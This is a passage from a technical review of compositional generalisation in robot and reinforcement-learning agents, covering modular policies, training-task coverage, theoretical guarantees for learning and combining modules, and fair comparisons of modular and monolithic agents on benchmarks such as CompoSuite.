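They then considered a stage-wise modular policy. A stage indicator σ determines from the situation which step the robot has reached, and the policy receives only the instruction for that step:

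π(a | z, l) = πₛ(a | z, lₛ), where s = σ(z)

While the robot presses a button, for example, its policy receives "blue button" but not the names of the object and container. For such a policy, the size of the gap is at most

sum over steps i of Mᵢ × (Aᵢ + Dᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the largest possible loss in step i, Aᵢ is the shift in that step's instruction, and Dᵢ is the average difference between q(z, a | lᵢ) and p(z, a | lᵢ). The term for combinations, B, has disappeared because the policy never receives the other instructions.

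But those instructions still affect what the robot encounters. A robot that has just used the left-hand container reaches for the blue button from the left. If in training it always used the right-hand container before pressing that button, this starting position is new, and the shift is part of Dᵢ. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a new sequence of skills can create starting states outside the demonstrations. The modular bound is also not always smaller, because it adds up a term for every step, and because Dᵢ can be as large as the combination shift it replaced if the camera shows which object is in which container.

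Wang and colleagues assume that the stage indicator is accurate. If it is inaccurate, a modular robot could follow the wrong instruction even if it has mastered every step.

### How many combinations does training need?

Wang and colleagues tested three families of tasks in simulation:

| Task | Choices | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Put an object in a container, then press a button | 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 |
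| Put two different objects in two different containers | 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 | 144 |

They trained policies by imitation on different subsets of the tasks, each of which included every object, container and button. When they compared subsets of different sizes, they kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, so training on more tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each.

Success levelled off when training covered about 8 tasks in the 16-task family and about 16 in the 64-task family. The next table shows results for policies from the 64-task family. A lower loss means the policy predicted the demonstrated actions better.

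| Training tasks | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9 |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3 |

The loss on trained tasks is almost the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to predict that the first policy will fail nearly every new task.

An unseen task such as "red cube, left container, blue button" contains three pairs: red cube and left container, red cube and blue button, and left container and blue button. Among policies trained on the same number of tasks, success tended to be higher on unseen tasks when more of their pairs had appeared in training. The effect was clearest with 12 or fewer training tasks, before success levelled off.

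This suggests choosing training tasks to cover all the pairs. There are 16 pairs of each of the three kinds, 48 in total. At least 16 tasks are necessary, because each of the 16 object–container pairs needs a task of its own. Sixteen are also enough if no pair ever repeats, since each task covers three pairs and 16 × 3 = 48. To construct such a set, number the values of each factor from 0 to 3, add the object's number to the container's, and subtract 4 if the total is 4 or more. The result is the number of the button:

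| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each button appears once in every row and once in every column, so every object and every container is paired with each button once. Statisticians call this an orthogonal design.

After training on 16 tasks that cover every pair once, the policy succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded on 78.6% overall. The second figure includes no unseen tasks, so it shows roughly what this kind of policy can achieve when nothing is new. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, probably because it allowed more demonstrations of each task.

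Covering the pairs may not always be enough. CompoSuite has 96 pairs of values, and a random set of 56 tasks covers about 98% of them on average. Yet the monolithic agent trained on such a set succeeded on a little over 40% of its training tasks but only 18% of unseen ones. That agent used reinforcement learning and had to control four different robot arms, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to require coverage of larger combinations.

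In the test with human demonstrations, a policy trained on 9 of 27 tasks succeeded on 13.0% of unseen tasks and 11.7% of trained ones. These similar rates are weak evidence of composition because the policy failed most of the tasks it was trained on.

### Lacking a skill or failing to call it up

An agent that fails on a new combination may lack one of the necessary skills, or it may have them all but not use the one the instruction requires, which is a failure of steering.

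To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on only four of the 64 tasks: object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. They then briefly trained it further with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate on those 60 rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same small number of demonstrations did much worse.

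One demonstration per task is very little training in how to grasp, place and press, so the first policy had probably learned these skills already and needed only to learn which instruction calls for which skill. The policy had seen each task once by the time it reached 54.7%, so that figure is not a success rate on unseen combinations. Further training on just the 16 tasks of an orthogonal design, which leaves most combinations unseen, produced a similar trend. The extra demonstrations also showed the robot new situations, so better matching of instructions to skills may not explain the whole improvement.

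The policy could succeed on the original four tasks without learning steering. Object 0 always went into container 0, so the policy could ignore the word for the container and still act correctly every time. "Use the container named" and "use the container that goes with this object" fit the training data equally well. A test on new combinations shows which rule the agent learned.

Yang and colleagues tested a robot that had trained only on putting cubes on plates of the same colour. When told to put a blue cube on a green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours and 9 of 60 with other combinations.

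They also recorded what several vision-language-action models did when given new pairs of familiar objects and targets. One model, GR00T N1.7, completed the instructed task in 2% of runs. In 65%, it completed a task from training that shared either the object or the target with the instruction, which is strong evidence that the instruction failed to steer it. In most of the remaining runs, it completed no known task, sometimes because it never grasped the object.

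Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, turned this distinction into a score called the language-following rate:

L = S / (S + D)

S is the share of runs that complete the instructed task, D is the share that complete a different task available in the same scene, and L is S / (S + D). On new combinations of familiar subtasks, the best single-arm model had an S of 46.7% and an L of 81.5%. D was therefore about 11%, and the robot completed nothing in the other 43% or so of runs. Completing the wrong task was a much smaller problem here than in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, perhaps because training covered 70 tasks in scenes where several were always possible.

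The score L excludes runs in which the robot completes no task. In those runs, the robot may have misunderstood the instruction, or understood it but dropped the object. An evaluator should report the share of such runs alongside L, because an agent that completed the right task once and nothing in 99 other attempts would have an L of 100%.

### When one choice depends on another

Covering all the pairs treats them as equally important, but only some choices depend on each other. In the 144-task family, Wang and colleagues told the robot the first object, the second object and the second container, but not the first container. The robot had to put the first object in any container except the one reserved for the second, so its first placement depended on an instruction for a later step.

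In one experiment, the robot always trained on 12 tasks, but the number of different pairs of first object and second container in those tasks varied from 12 down to 4. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put both objects in the same container. Its success on trained tasks went up, probably because it saw more demonstrations of each pair. Testing only on trained tasks would therefore have favored the training set with the fewest pairs, even though it led to the least success on unseen tasks.

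When the steps were independent, as with the object, container and button, a stage-wise modular policy with a perfect stage indicator did well on unseen tasks even after training on few combinations. But this kind of policy can fail when the steps depend on each other, because it doesn't receive the name of the second container while it places the first object. If that container is equally likely to be any of the four, the robot will wrongly choose it for the first object a quarter of the time, however much it trains. A policy that received the full instruction made this mistake much less often once its training covered every relevant pair.

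Removing the combination term from the bound can therefore leave a high loss on trained tasks if the policy lacks information it needs. The agent would then perform poorly on both seen and unseen tasks, even if the gap between them were small.

### Held-out tasks that don't test composition

If a new task contains something the agent has never met, failure shows that the agent lacks a part, not that it cannot combine parts. MESA therefore tests new combinations and new object categories separately. On new categories, the best single-arm model completed the instructed task in 26.4% of runs, with a language-following rate of 44.1%. Compared with new combinations, it completed a wrong task three times as often (about 33% of runs) and no task about as often (40%). Averaging the two tests would have hidden this difference. In *LocoManiLab*, one test combines new tasks with new surroundings, so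 either could cause a low score.

A test can also be too easy, and random splits often are. In CompoSuite, each task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in just one of its four values. If 224 of the 256 tasks are in training, an unseen task has an average of 12 × 224/255, or about 10.5, trained neighbours. In more than 99% of cases, every set of three of its values also appears together in training, so only the combination of all four is new.

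An agent could succeed on an unseen task by reusing its policy for a similar one. The original CompoSuite study checked for this by finding the neighbouring policy that worked best on each unseen task where an agent had some success. That policy's success explained only 19% of the variation in the monolithic agent's success, so copying a neighbour was probably not the main explanation. Still, a high score on a random split shows at most that the agent can fill small gaps between the combinations it trained on.

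Other splits of the same 256 tasks are harder. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) held back all 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object, and trained on the other 240. Each unseen task has six trained neighbours, and its pairing of arm and wall never appears in training. In the restricted split, an unseen task has about one trained neighbour on average. A report could describe any of the three splits as a test of compositional generalisation.

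Evaluators can deliberately vary the overlap between training and testing. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) treats the possible combinations as a grid and removes blocks whose size, number and position can be adjusted. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gradually makes each component more common in training and less common in testing, or the reverse, while keeping the two sets of combinations separate. It also groups equivalent combinations and controls how many groups appear in both training and testing, since a combination that looks new may be equivalent to a trained one. With either method, an evaluator can plot success against overlap and find where the agent begins to fail.

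## What theory guarantees about learning and recombining parts

A test on held-out tasks shows whether one agent has recombined what it learned, while a theorem can show that every agent of a certain kind must do so under certain conditions. The bound for stage-wise policies was a result of this type, but it assumed the division into stages was already known. Other theorems concern how agents learn their parts from data, or show that a formula combines finished parts correctly. A real robot would break some condition of each theorem, so it matters which condition would fail first and what the agent would then lose.

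### How data requirements grow with dimension

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates how the amount of training data a network needs depends on the dimension m of its input, which is the number of quantities that can vary independently. To get exact formulas, the paper replaces the network with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of features of the input.

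In this model, the correct output is a weighted sum of infinitely many features, but a network with p parameters can adjust only the first p weights. It learns from n examples, and if several settings fit them equally well, it uses the one with the smallest weights. The true weights are random, and the variance of weight i is

λᵢ = c × [i^(−1/Ω^m) − (i + 1)^(−1/Ω^m)]

These variances add up to c, which is also the average squared error of a network that always outputs 0. The constant Ω controls how quickly the task becomes more complex as m grows, and fitting the model to experiments gave Ω = 1.57. Roughly Ω^(2m) weights matter, which is 91 for five dimensions and about 8,300 for ten.

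If the network has one output and at least two more examples than parameters, its expected error on new inputs is

error = c × (p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m) × [1 + p/(n − p − 1)]

The part before the bracket is the error from features the network can't represent. The bracket adds the error these features cause by also acting as noise in the training data.

Boopathy and colleagues then considered a modular network whose output is a sum:

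ŷ(x) = (ŷ₁(U₁x) + … + ŷ_K(U_K x)) / √K

Each projection Uⱼ reduces the input to b numbers, and module j receives only those numbers. If the correct output is also a sum of functions of b numbers each, b replaces m in the error formula. The table shows the results for c = 1, b = 1, 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples.

| Input dimension | Monolithic error | Modular error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
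| 2 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.014 |

With ten dimensions, the monolithic network does slightly worse than one that always outputs 0. Making it larger helps only if the amount of data also grows. Under the same model, reaching an error of 0.5 requires at least 2^(Ω^m) − 1 parameters and about half as many examples. This formula gives about 740 parameters for five dimensions and more than 10²⁷ for ten, and it grows faster than exponentially. Boopathy and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which roughly matches their results for two to nine dimensions.

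They also describe the modular network's data requirement as independent of dimension. This is true for a fixed number of parameters p, but p has to include the m × b weights in a projection, so the network needs data at least in proportion to m. That is still far better than exponential growth.

In a realistic agent, the assumption that each module needs only a few fixed combinations of the inputs would probably fail first. A potato can appear anywhere in a camera image, so no fixed projection isolates it. A module that needs the whole image has b = m, and the advantage disappears. Additivity can also fail, though with a smaller effect. If the correct grip on a potato depends on the heat of the pan, one module can take both quantities as input. Its error is then 0.067 (the table's second row) instead of 0.014.

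### A learning rule for finding each module's inputs

The linear model also makes it look easy to learn the projections. In practice, modular networks with random initial projections often fail to find the right ones, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a rule for choosing the projections before ordinary training begins:

1. Start a module with a random projection.
2. Take a batch of training examples and find the smallest weights with which the module could fit them.
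3. Adjust the projection to make those weights smaller, then repeat with another batch.
4. Do the same for every module, then train the whole network by ordinary gradient descent.

The rule relies on the idea that a module that receives the wrong inputs needs large weights to fit the data. If y is the list of correct outputs and the matrix S contains the similarity of every pair of examples after projection, the sum of the squared weights is yᵀS⁻¹y. Suppose there are two examples, a hot pan with correct output 1 and a cold pan with correct output −1, and the food is about equally wet in both. If their similarity is s, the sum is 2/(1 − s). A projection onto heat might give a similarity of 0.1 and a sum of 2.2, while a projection onto wetness might give a similarity of 0.9 and a sum of 20. The rule therefore moves the projection towards heat.

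In the first test, the correct output was a sum of wavy functions, each varying along one direction of the input. Networks trained with the rule needed the least data to reach an error of 1.5. Without the rule, the modular network needed more data than the monolithic one. Even with the rule, the amount of data needed grew with dimension, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training. The error target was lenient. If each function was a sum of three sine waves, as in the paper's illustration, a network that always output 0 would reach it on average.

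The second test, Compositional CIFAR-10, joined up to eight small photographs into one input, and the network had to classify each one. The table shows the average accuracy per photograph for inputs of six photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The last column covers only combinations of classes that had not appeared in training.

| Network | Ordinary test (%) | Unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
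| Monolithic | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Modular, without the rule | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Modular, with the rule | 50.5 | 49.9 |

The modular network with the rule was the most accurate, but all three networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unseen combinations. Since the monolithic network recombined what it knew almost as well, the modular network's advantage seems to come from learning to recognise photographs with less data. The modules also had two advantages that the monolithic network lacked. They shared one set of weights, because the problem is the same for every photograph, and the researchers chose a similarity measure to suit each task.

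### Does training make modules specialise?

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a network learns a general rule when a shortcut also fits the data. In the main example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects in a maze. Its input describes the object's size, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1. The input also includes a label unit for each object, which is r for that object and 0 for the others. The agent outputs three turns, which depend on the features, and a memorised routine that differs for every object.

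The agent could learn the turns from the features or from the labels. Learning from the labels requires seeing all eight objects. Learning from the features takes fewer examples because they vary in only three independent directions. Three examples are enough if no two are exact opposites, which is true of 57% of random sets of three. Four are enough 91% of the time, and five always are. Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic if the turns depend only on the features and the features affect only the turns.

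They proved that a network without modules never learns a systematic mapping on data of this kind. The proof covers linear networks with one hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as examples. The networks must be trained from small random weights by gradient descent on the squared error, in small steps. These networks learn the correlations in their data as a few separate patterns. The pattern that connects features to turns also contains the labels, because each label always appears with the same features. The network therefore can't learn the rule without also learning some of the shortcut.

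The formulas of Jarvis and colleagues also show how large that part is. With f features and k copies of the labels, the strength of the connection from labels to turns, divided by the strength of the connection from features to turns, is

r × √(k / 2^f)

For three features, one copy and r = 2, this is 0.71. For ten features it is only 0.06, so the theorem rules out a perfectly systematic mapping but not a nearly systematic one. A network can even rely considerably on labels without making the wrong turns. If a linear network trains on seven of the eight objects with r = 2, its output for the eighth is 5/9 of the correct value. The output is weak because the network has never used that label, but it has the right sign.

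Dividing the network into modules helps only if each module has the right inputs and outputs. Suppose one module produces the turns and another produces the routines, but both receive the whole input. The features that determine the turns no longer have to help produce the routines, but the turns depend on the labels exactly as much as before. The mapping becomes systematic only when the module for turns receives only the features. If that module also has to produce some of the routines, it behaves like an undivided network.

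In one experiment, nonlinear networks received pictures of three handwritten digits and had to identify both the individual digits and the whole number they formed, from 0 to 999. A network with separate modules for these two tasks identified individual digits in new pictures with almost no error, while a network with shared layers did much worse. Neither network could identify whole numbers in new pictures.

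The exact guarantee requires someone to separate the general inputs from the specific ones before training. This is the first condition to fail in a realistic agent, since a camera provides both in the same pixels. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for the colour red that also learns to detect the Ferrari logo, because the two often appear together. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the module may fail to find a red ball.

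### Which training tasks identify the modules?

Even if training finds a perfect fit, the fit may use the wrong modules. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved when this can't happen. In their setting, a student network learns to copy a teacher network. The teacher has M modules, each of which is a full set of first-layer weights, and each task blends a few of them:

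W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Θₘ contains the weights of module m, and zₘ is the amount of that module in the task. The student is built the same way but isn't given the teacher's blend. It receives demonstrations of each task and finds a blend of its own modules that reproduces those demonstrations. The teacher and the student are both hypernetworks, networks that generate the weights of another network.

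The theorem has six conditions:

1. Every module appears in at least one training task.
2. The training tasks connect all the modules, so no group of modules appears only apart from the rest.
3. The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and no more modules than input dimensions.
4. The demonstrations cover every possible input, and the training tasks include enough different blends of each set of modules.
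5. The teacher's weights avoid certain degenerate cases.
6. The student reproduces the training tasks perfectly.

Under these conditions, the student can reproduce every blend of the teacher's modules, including combinations that never appeared in training. It also recovers the modules themselves, though it may store them as mixtures of one another, with the hidden units in a different order or with reversed signs. The number of training tasks needed grows only linearly with the number of modules. With 20 modules, for example, 19 overlapping pairs connect them all, and three random blends of each pair are enough. After training on these 57 tasks, the student can reproduce blends from any of more than a million possible sets of modules.

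The second condition matters even when training covers every module. Suppose a teacher has six modules and the training tasks blend 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. A student trained on these tasks can still fail on a blend of 1 and 6. Adding blends of 3 and 4 to the training tasks solves the problem.

The failure occurs because swapping two hidden units doesn't change a network's output. The student may therefore store modules 4 to 6 with their units in a different order from modules 1 to 3. The table shows a simple case with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each unit outputs the signal it receives if positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two results.

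| | Unit 1 receives | Unit 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1, teacher and student | x₁ | x₂ |
| Module 6, teacher | x₂ | −x₁ |
| Module 6, student | −x₁ | x₂ |
| Sum of both, teacher | x₁ + x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| Sum of both, student | 0 | 2x₂ |

Each of the student's modules works perfectly on its own, but their sum is wrong. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. No other combination of the modules fixes this, because the teacher also outputs 1 when x₁ is −1, and the student's first unit can respond to only one of those two inputs and its second unit to neither.

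Wang and colleagues trained their robot on a disconnected set of this kind, four of 64 tasks, and it failed almost every new combination. The theorem doesn't cover that robot's network, but it gives a reason to check that training tasks are connected.

Schug and colleagues also trained hypernetworks on limited data, along with two monolithic designs. One adapted only its output layer to each task, and the other adapted all its weights from a shared starting point. Only the hypernetworks were accurate on held-out combinations, but they did worse than the monolithic networks when one module never appeared in training. In a grid world where each goal combined a maze, an object, an interaction and a part of the maze, the hypernetworks chose the best action for new goals more often than the monolithic networks did.

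In all these tests, the student received demonstrations of each new task so that it could find the right blend. The kitchen robot has a harder problem because it must slice a mushroom given only an instruction. The theorem guarantees that a suitable blend exists, but not that the agent can find it from the instruction.

For a realistic agent, the third condition would fail first, because modern networks usually have far more capacity than their tasks require. A student with a module for every training task could fit every task without learning what the tasks share, so a perfect fit would no longer guarantee success on new combinations. In experiments where each module was either present or absent, a slightly oversized student recovered the modules best. Recovery was clearly worse when the student had more than eight times as many hidden units as the teacher and more than twice as many modules.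 The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find a perfect fit, and the collapse of learned routers shows that training can leave a modular network with a poor solution.

Other work extends this approach to different networks. Qian and colleagues found that deep blocks in their hand-built modular networks learned the correct component functions up to a scaling factor. When the blocks were shallow, the shared layers after them performed part of the computation. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, showed that the attention layers of a transformer can also be written as a hypernetwork. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for identifying reusable reasoning skills in language models and the mechanisms that pass information between them.

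### Combining experts that are already trained

If the modules already exist, an agent only has to learn how to combine them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) analysed language models made up of experts that were each trained on one domain and then frozen. A small gate sets how much each expert contributes to the probability of a text.

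They argue that such a model can avoid a limit that applies to monolithic models. The argument uses an identity about errors, where error means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones:

average error on the separate domains = error on the mixture + diversity of the domains

Suppose half the texts are recipes and half are chess games, so the diversity is ln 2, or 0.69. A perfect model of the mixture gives each recipe half the probability that a perfect model of recipes would, so its error on recipes is 0.69. Cortes and colleagues call this interference. However, the identity holds for any single probability distribution, including the one the gate produces. The gated model's probabilities must also add up to 1 over recipes and chess games together, so its average error on the separate domains can't fall below 0.69 either.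 The paper's bound for the gated model concerns its error on the mixture, which a monolithic model can also reduce to zero, so the comparison doesn't show that modular models have an advantage.

A second theorem bounds the difference between the gated model's loss on training data and on new data. The bound depends on the complexity of the gate but not on the much larger complexity of the experts, which suggests that a small gate needs few examples. However, the theorem assumes that no text is extremely improbable, and the bound contains the factor e^M, where M is the largest absolute value of an expert's log-probability. If a text has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, this factor is at least 10²⁰. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for ordinary texts, although a small gate may still need little data in practice.

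### Choosing among stored policies

Reinforcement learning has exact guarantees for combining finished policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks with different rewards in an environment that otherwise stays the same. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ:

reward = φ · w

The features describe what happens at each step, and the weights w describe what the current task values. For each stored policy, the agent learns successor features ψ, the expected total of each feature if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. Later features usually count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The value of policy i on a new task is then

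Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

The agent can calculate this value without further learning as soon as it has the new weights. Generalised policy improvement then chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

chosen action = the a with the highest maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them because the agent chooses again at each step.

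For example, suppose an agent moves through a grid with five rows and four columns and an object in each corner. It starts in the top row, one step from a red ball, two from a blue box, five from a red box and six from a blue ball. The run ends when the agent reaches an object. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, a wanted object gives 1, an unwanted object gives 0, and there is no discounting. The agent has stored two policies, one that goes to the nearest red object and one that goes to the nearest box.

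From the starting position, the red policy reaches the red ball in one step and the box policy reaches the blue box in two. If the red ball is worth 0.3 and the blue box 1 in a new task, the red policy is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the box policy is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent correctly goes to the blue box.

The guarantee can hold even when the agent performs poorly. Suppose the new task requires reaching an object that is both red and a box. The best policy walks five steps to the red box and earns 0.5. Neither stored policy goes to that box from the start or from any neighbouring square, so their values are −0.1 and −0.2. The agent goes to the red ball and earns −0.1, which is no worse than either stored policy.

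The assumption that the stored values are exact is the first to fail in a realistic agent. If they can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.005 allows a loss of 1, as much reward as the agent could get by reaching a wanted object. The method may still work well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A change in the environment is worse, because the successor features then predict events that no longer happen. For example, a robot with a new gripper would have to relearn its successor features.

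### Working out "and" and "or" on the grid

The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues solves the problem of the red box, because its extended value functions keep a separate entry for every end state. If Q(s, g, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then heading for end state g, the rules for tasks A and B are:

- A or B: Q(s, g, a) = max(Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a))
- A and B: Q(s, g, a) = min(Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a))
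- not A: Q(s, g, a) = Q_all(s, g, a) + Q_none(s, g, a) − Q_A(s, g, a)

Q_all is the value function when every end state is desirable, and Q_none is the value function when none is. The table gives the value of the best first step towards each object on the grid.

| Task | Red ball | Blue box | Red box | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Box | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
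| Red or box | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Red and box | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Not red | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

For "red or box", the highest value is 0.9, so the agent goes to the red ball. For "red and box", the highest value is 0.5, so the agent goes to the red box. Generalised policy improvement missed the red box because neither stored policy went there from the start. It would have succeeded with four stored policies, one for each object. It can also handle graded preferences, such as a red ball worth 0.3, whereas the Boolean rules treat each object as either wanted or unwanted.

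The Boolean rules require each action to have only one possible outcome, and this is the condition that would fail first on a physical robot. Suppose the agent stands five steps from both the red ball and the blue box, next to a chute that takes it to one of them at random in a single step. For "red or box", the chute is worth 0.9, because either object will do. For an agent that wants only the red ball, or only the blue box, the chute is worth at most 0.4, since it leads to the wrong object half of the time. The "or" rule takes the higher of these two single-object values, so it also gives the chute at most 0.4. The agent therefore walks and earns 0.5 rather than 0.9, so its combined policy is not optimal.

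"And" also has a narrower meaning in these rules than in everyday instructions. "Red and box" describes one object with both properties. An instruction to fetch a ball and a box involves two objects, so the agent would have to run one skill after another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

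## Comparing modular and monolithic agents fairly

The theorems above give conditions under which separate parts should help an agent. To test whether these parts help in practice, researchers train a modular and a monolithic agent and compare their success on unseen tasks. They can attribute a difference in success to modularity only if the agents are otherwise similar. This is hard to arrange because modular agents often get extra resources, such as more weights, more labels or a second round of training.

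### What a fair comparison holds equal

| Hold equal | How a difference can create a false advantage | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A larger network can fit more tasks, whatever its structure | Report the total and the number active on one task |
| Data and training time | Modules that train in a second stage get more practice | Give the monolithic network the same extra training |
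| Tuning | The best of many attempts looks good partly by luck | Use equal search budgets, then rerun the chosen settings |
| Task labels | One agent receives the parts of a task, the other only its number | Give both agents the same description |
| Knowledge of the task's structure | The designers have already solved part of the problem | Keep the modules but remove the restrictions on their wiring |
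| Rewards | An agent with a reward for each module gets more detailed feedback | Train the monolithic agent on the same rewards |
| Test conditions | A longer time limit raises success | Rerun both agents under one set of rules |

Comparisons should report two parameter counts for a modular network: the weights it stores and the weights it uses for each command. Suppose each of the kitchen robot's six modules has 10,000 weights, and any one command uses two of them. The network stores 60,000 weights but uses only 20,000 at a time. A monolithic network with 20,000 weights matches its computation per command but has a third of the storage, while one with 60,000 matches its storage but does three times as much computation. Either match can be reasonable, depending on whether the comparison is meant to hold computation or storage equal.

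Luck in tuning can have a large effect on a comparison. If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 20 runs will be about 9 points above the average, even if all 20 settings are equally good. Researchers who try 20 settings for their modular agent and one for the monolithic baseline could therefore report a 9-point advantage that is due only to luck.

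The choice of task labels can determine the result of a comparison before training starts. If one robot receives "slice" and "mushroom" as separate labels and another receives only "command 6", the second cannot work out what an unseen command requires.

Knowledge of the task's structure is the hardest thing to equalise between modular and monolithic agents, because dividing a network into modules is itself a way of supplying that knowledge. A comparison in which only the modular agent has this knowledge can fairly test whether designers who know a task's parts should build them into the network, but not whether modular agents discover those parts for themselves.

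Comparing the agents on their training tasks also helps, because a modular agent that does better on unseen tasks may have learned everything better, with no special ability to recombine what it learned.

### Robot-arm results on CompoSuite

Hussing and colleagues held several of these factors equal in their offline study. Every network trained on the same recorded data and received the same 93 numbers as input, including labels for the arm, object, obstacle and objective. All settings except the batch size were a software library's defaults. The researchers trained both kinds of network by behavioural cloning and by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which also uses the recorded rewards to learn which actions work better.

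Each cell in the table gives the percentage of success on trained tasks, then on unseen ones.

| Training data | Cloning, monolithic | Cloning, modular | IQL, monolithic | IQL, modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 tasks, expert | 87 / 73 | 97 / 88 | 65 / 68 | 90 / 86 |
| 224 tasks, from an agent with 30% success | 24 / 21 | 28 / 22 | 30 / 24 | 47 / 38 |
| 224 tasks, from an agent still learning | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
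| 56 tasks, one with the IIWA arm, expert | 95 / 2 | 98 / 11 | 70 / 3 | 95 / 18 |
| 56 tasks, one pick-and-place, expert | 88 / 6 | 97 / 13 | 64 / 7 | 93 / 16 |
| 56 tasks, one with the hollow box, expert | 92 / 8 | 97 / 25 | 69 / 11 | 97 / 14 |

When both networks were trained by cloning expert data from 224 tasks, the modular network led the monolithic one by 15 percentage points on unseen tasks. It already led by 10 points on trained tasks, so only about 5 points are specific to new combinations. The lead depended on the quality of the data. Both networks had about the same success on unseen tasks when they cloned a mediocre agent, and the modular network had no advantage when the data came from an agent still learning.

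When the IIWA arm appeared in only one training task, both networks mostly failed on the arm's other tasks. The modular network succeeded 11% of the time and the monolithic network 2%, but this difference is uncertain because the modular figure has a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs. IQL's 18% is better evidence of a small advantage, since its standard deviation is only 4 points. The modular network may have failed partly because its IIWA module had trained on signals from only one combination of the other modules.

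The designers told the modular network four things in advance:

1. Every task consists of an obstacle, an object, an objective and an arm. The network has 16 modules, one for each possible value.
2. The task labels determine which four modules to use, so the network doesn't have to learn a router.
3. Each module needs only part of the observation. An object module, for example, receives the object's position but not the arm's joint angles.
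4. The modules work in a fixed order, from obstacle to object to objective to arm.

The monolithic network received the same numbers and labels but had to learn how they fit together. The study therefore measures the value of being given the correct wiring, but can't show that a modular network would discover it.

Policy size probably doesn't explain the result. Hussing and colleagues don't say that they matched parameter counts, but their layer sizes imply about 92,000 parameters for the monolithic policy and roughly 104,000 for the modular one. The modular policy uses only about a quarter of its parameters on each task.

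A bigger concern is that the expert demonstrations came from an agent with the same modular architecture, so a modular network may copy them more easily than a monolithic one. Demonstrations from separate single-task experts would remove this possible advantage.

The original CompoSuite experiments avoided this problem because their agents learned from their own experience, using PPO. The experiments also matched the agents' total number of parameters. The modular agent had the same kind of advance knowledge as in the offline study, yet its advantage depended heavily on the number of training tasks.

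| Training tasks | Monolithic, unseen tasks (%) | Modular, unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 random tasks | 41 | 88 |
| 56 random tasks | 18 | 8 |
| 32 tasks, all with the IIWA arm | 49 | 12 |
| 56 tasks, one of them pick-and-place | 9 | 1 |

The researchers attribute the poor results in the third row to how few tasks train each module. Each module trains on about 56 tasks when there are 224 in total, and on 14 when there are 56. With 32 IIWA tasks, each object, obstacle and objective module trains on only about 8, while every weight in a monolithic network trains on all 32.

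This can't be the whole explanation, since the modular network kept a small lead in the offline study with 56 tasks. In that study, the modular networks succeeded on at least 93% of their training tasks, whereas the agents that learned from experience succeeded on little more than 40%. Good demonstrations may let a module learn its function from fewer tasks. The modular origin of those demonstrations may also have helped, and we can't separate these explanations using the two studies.

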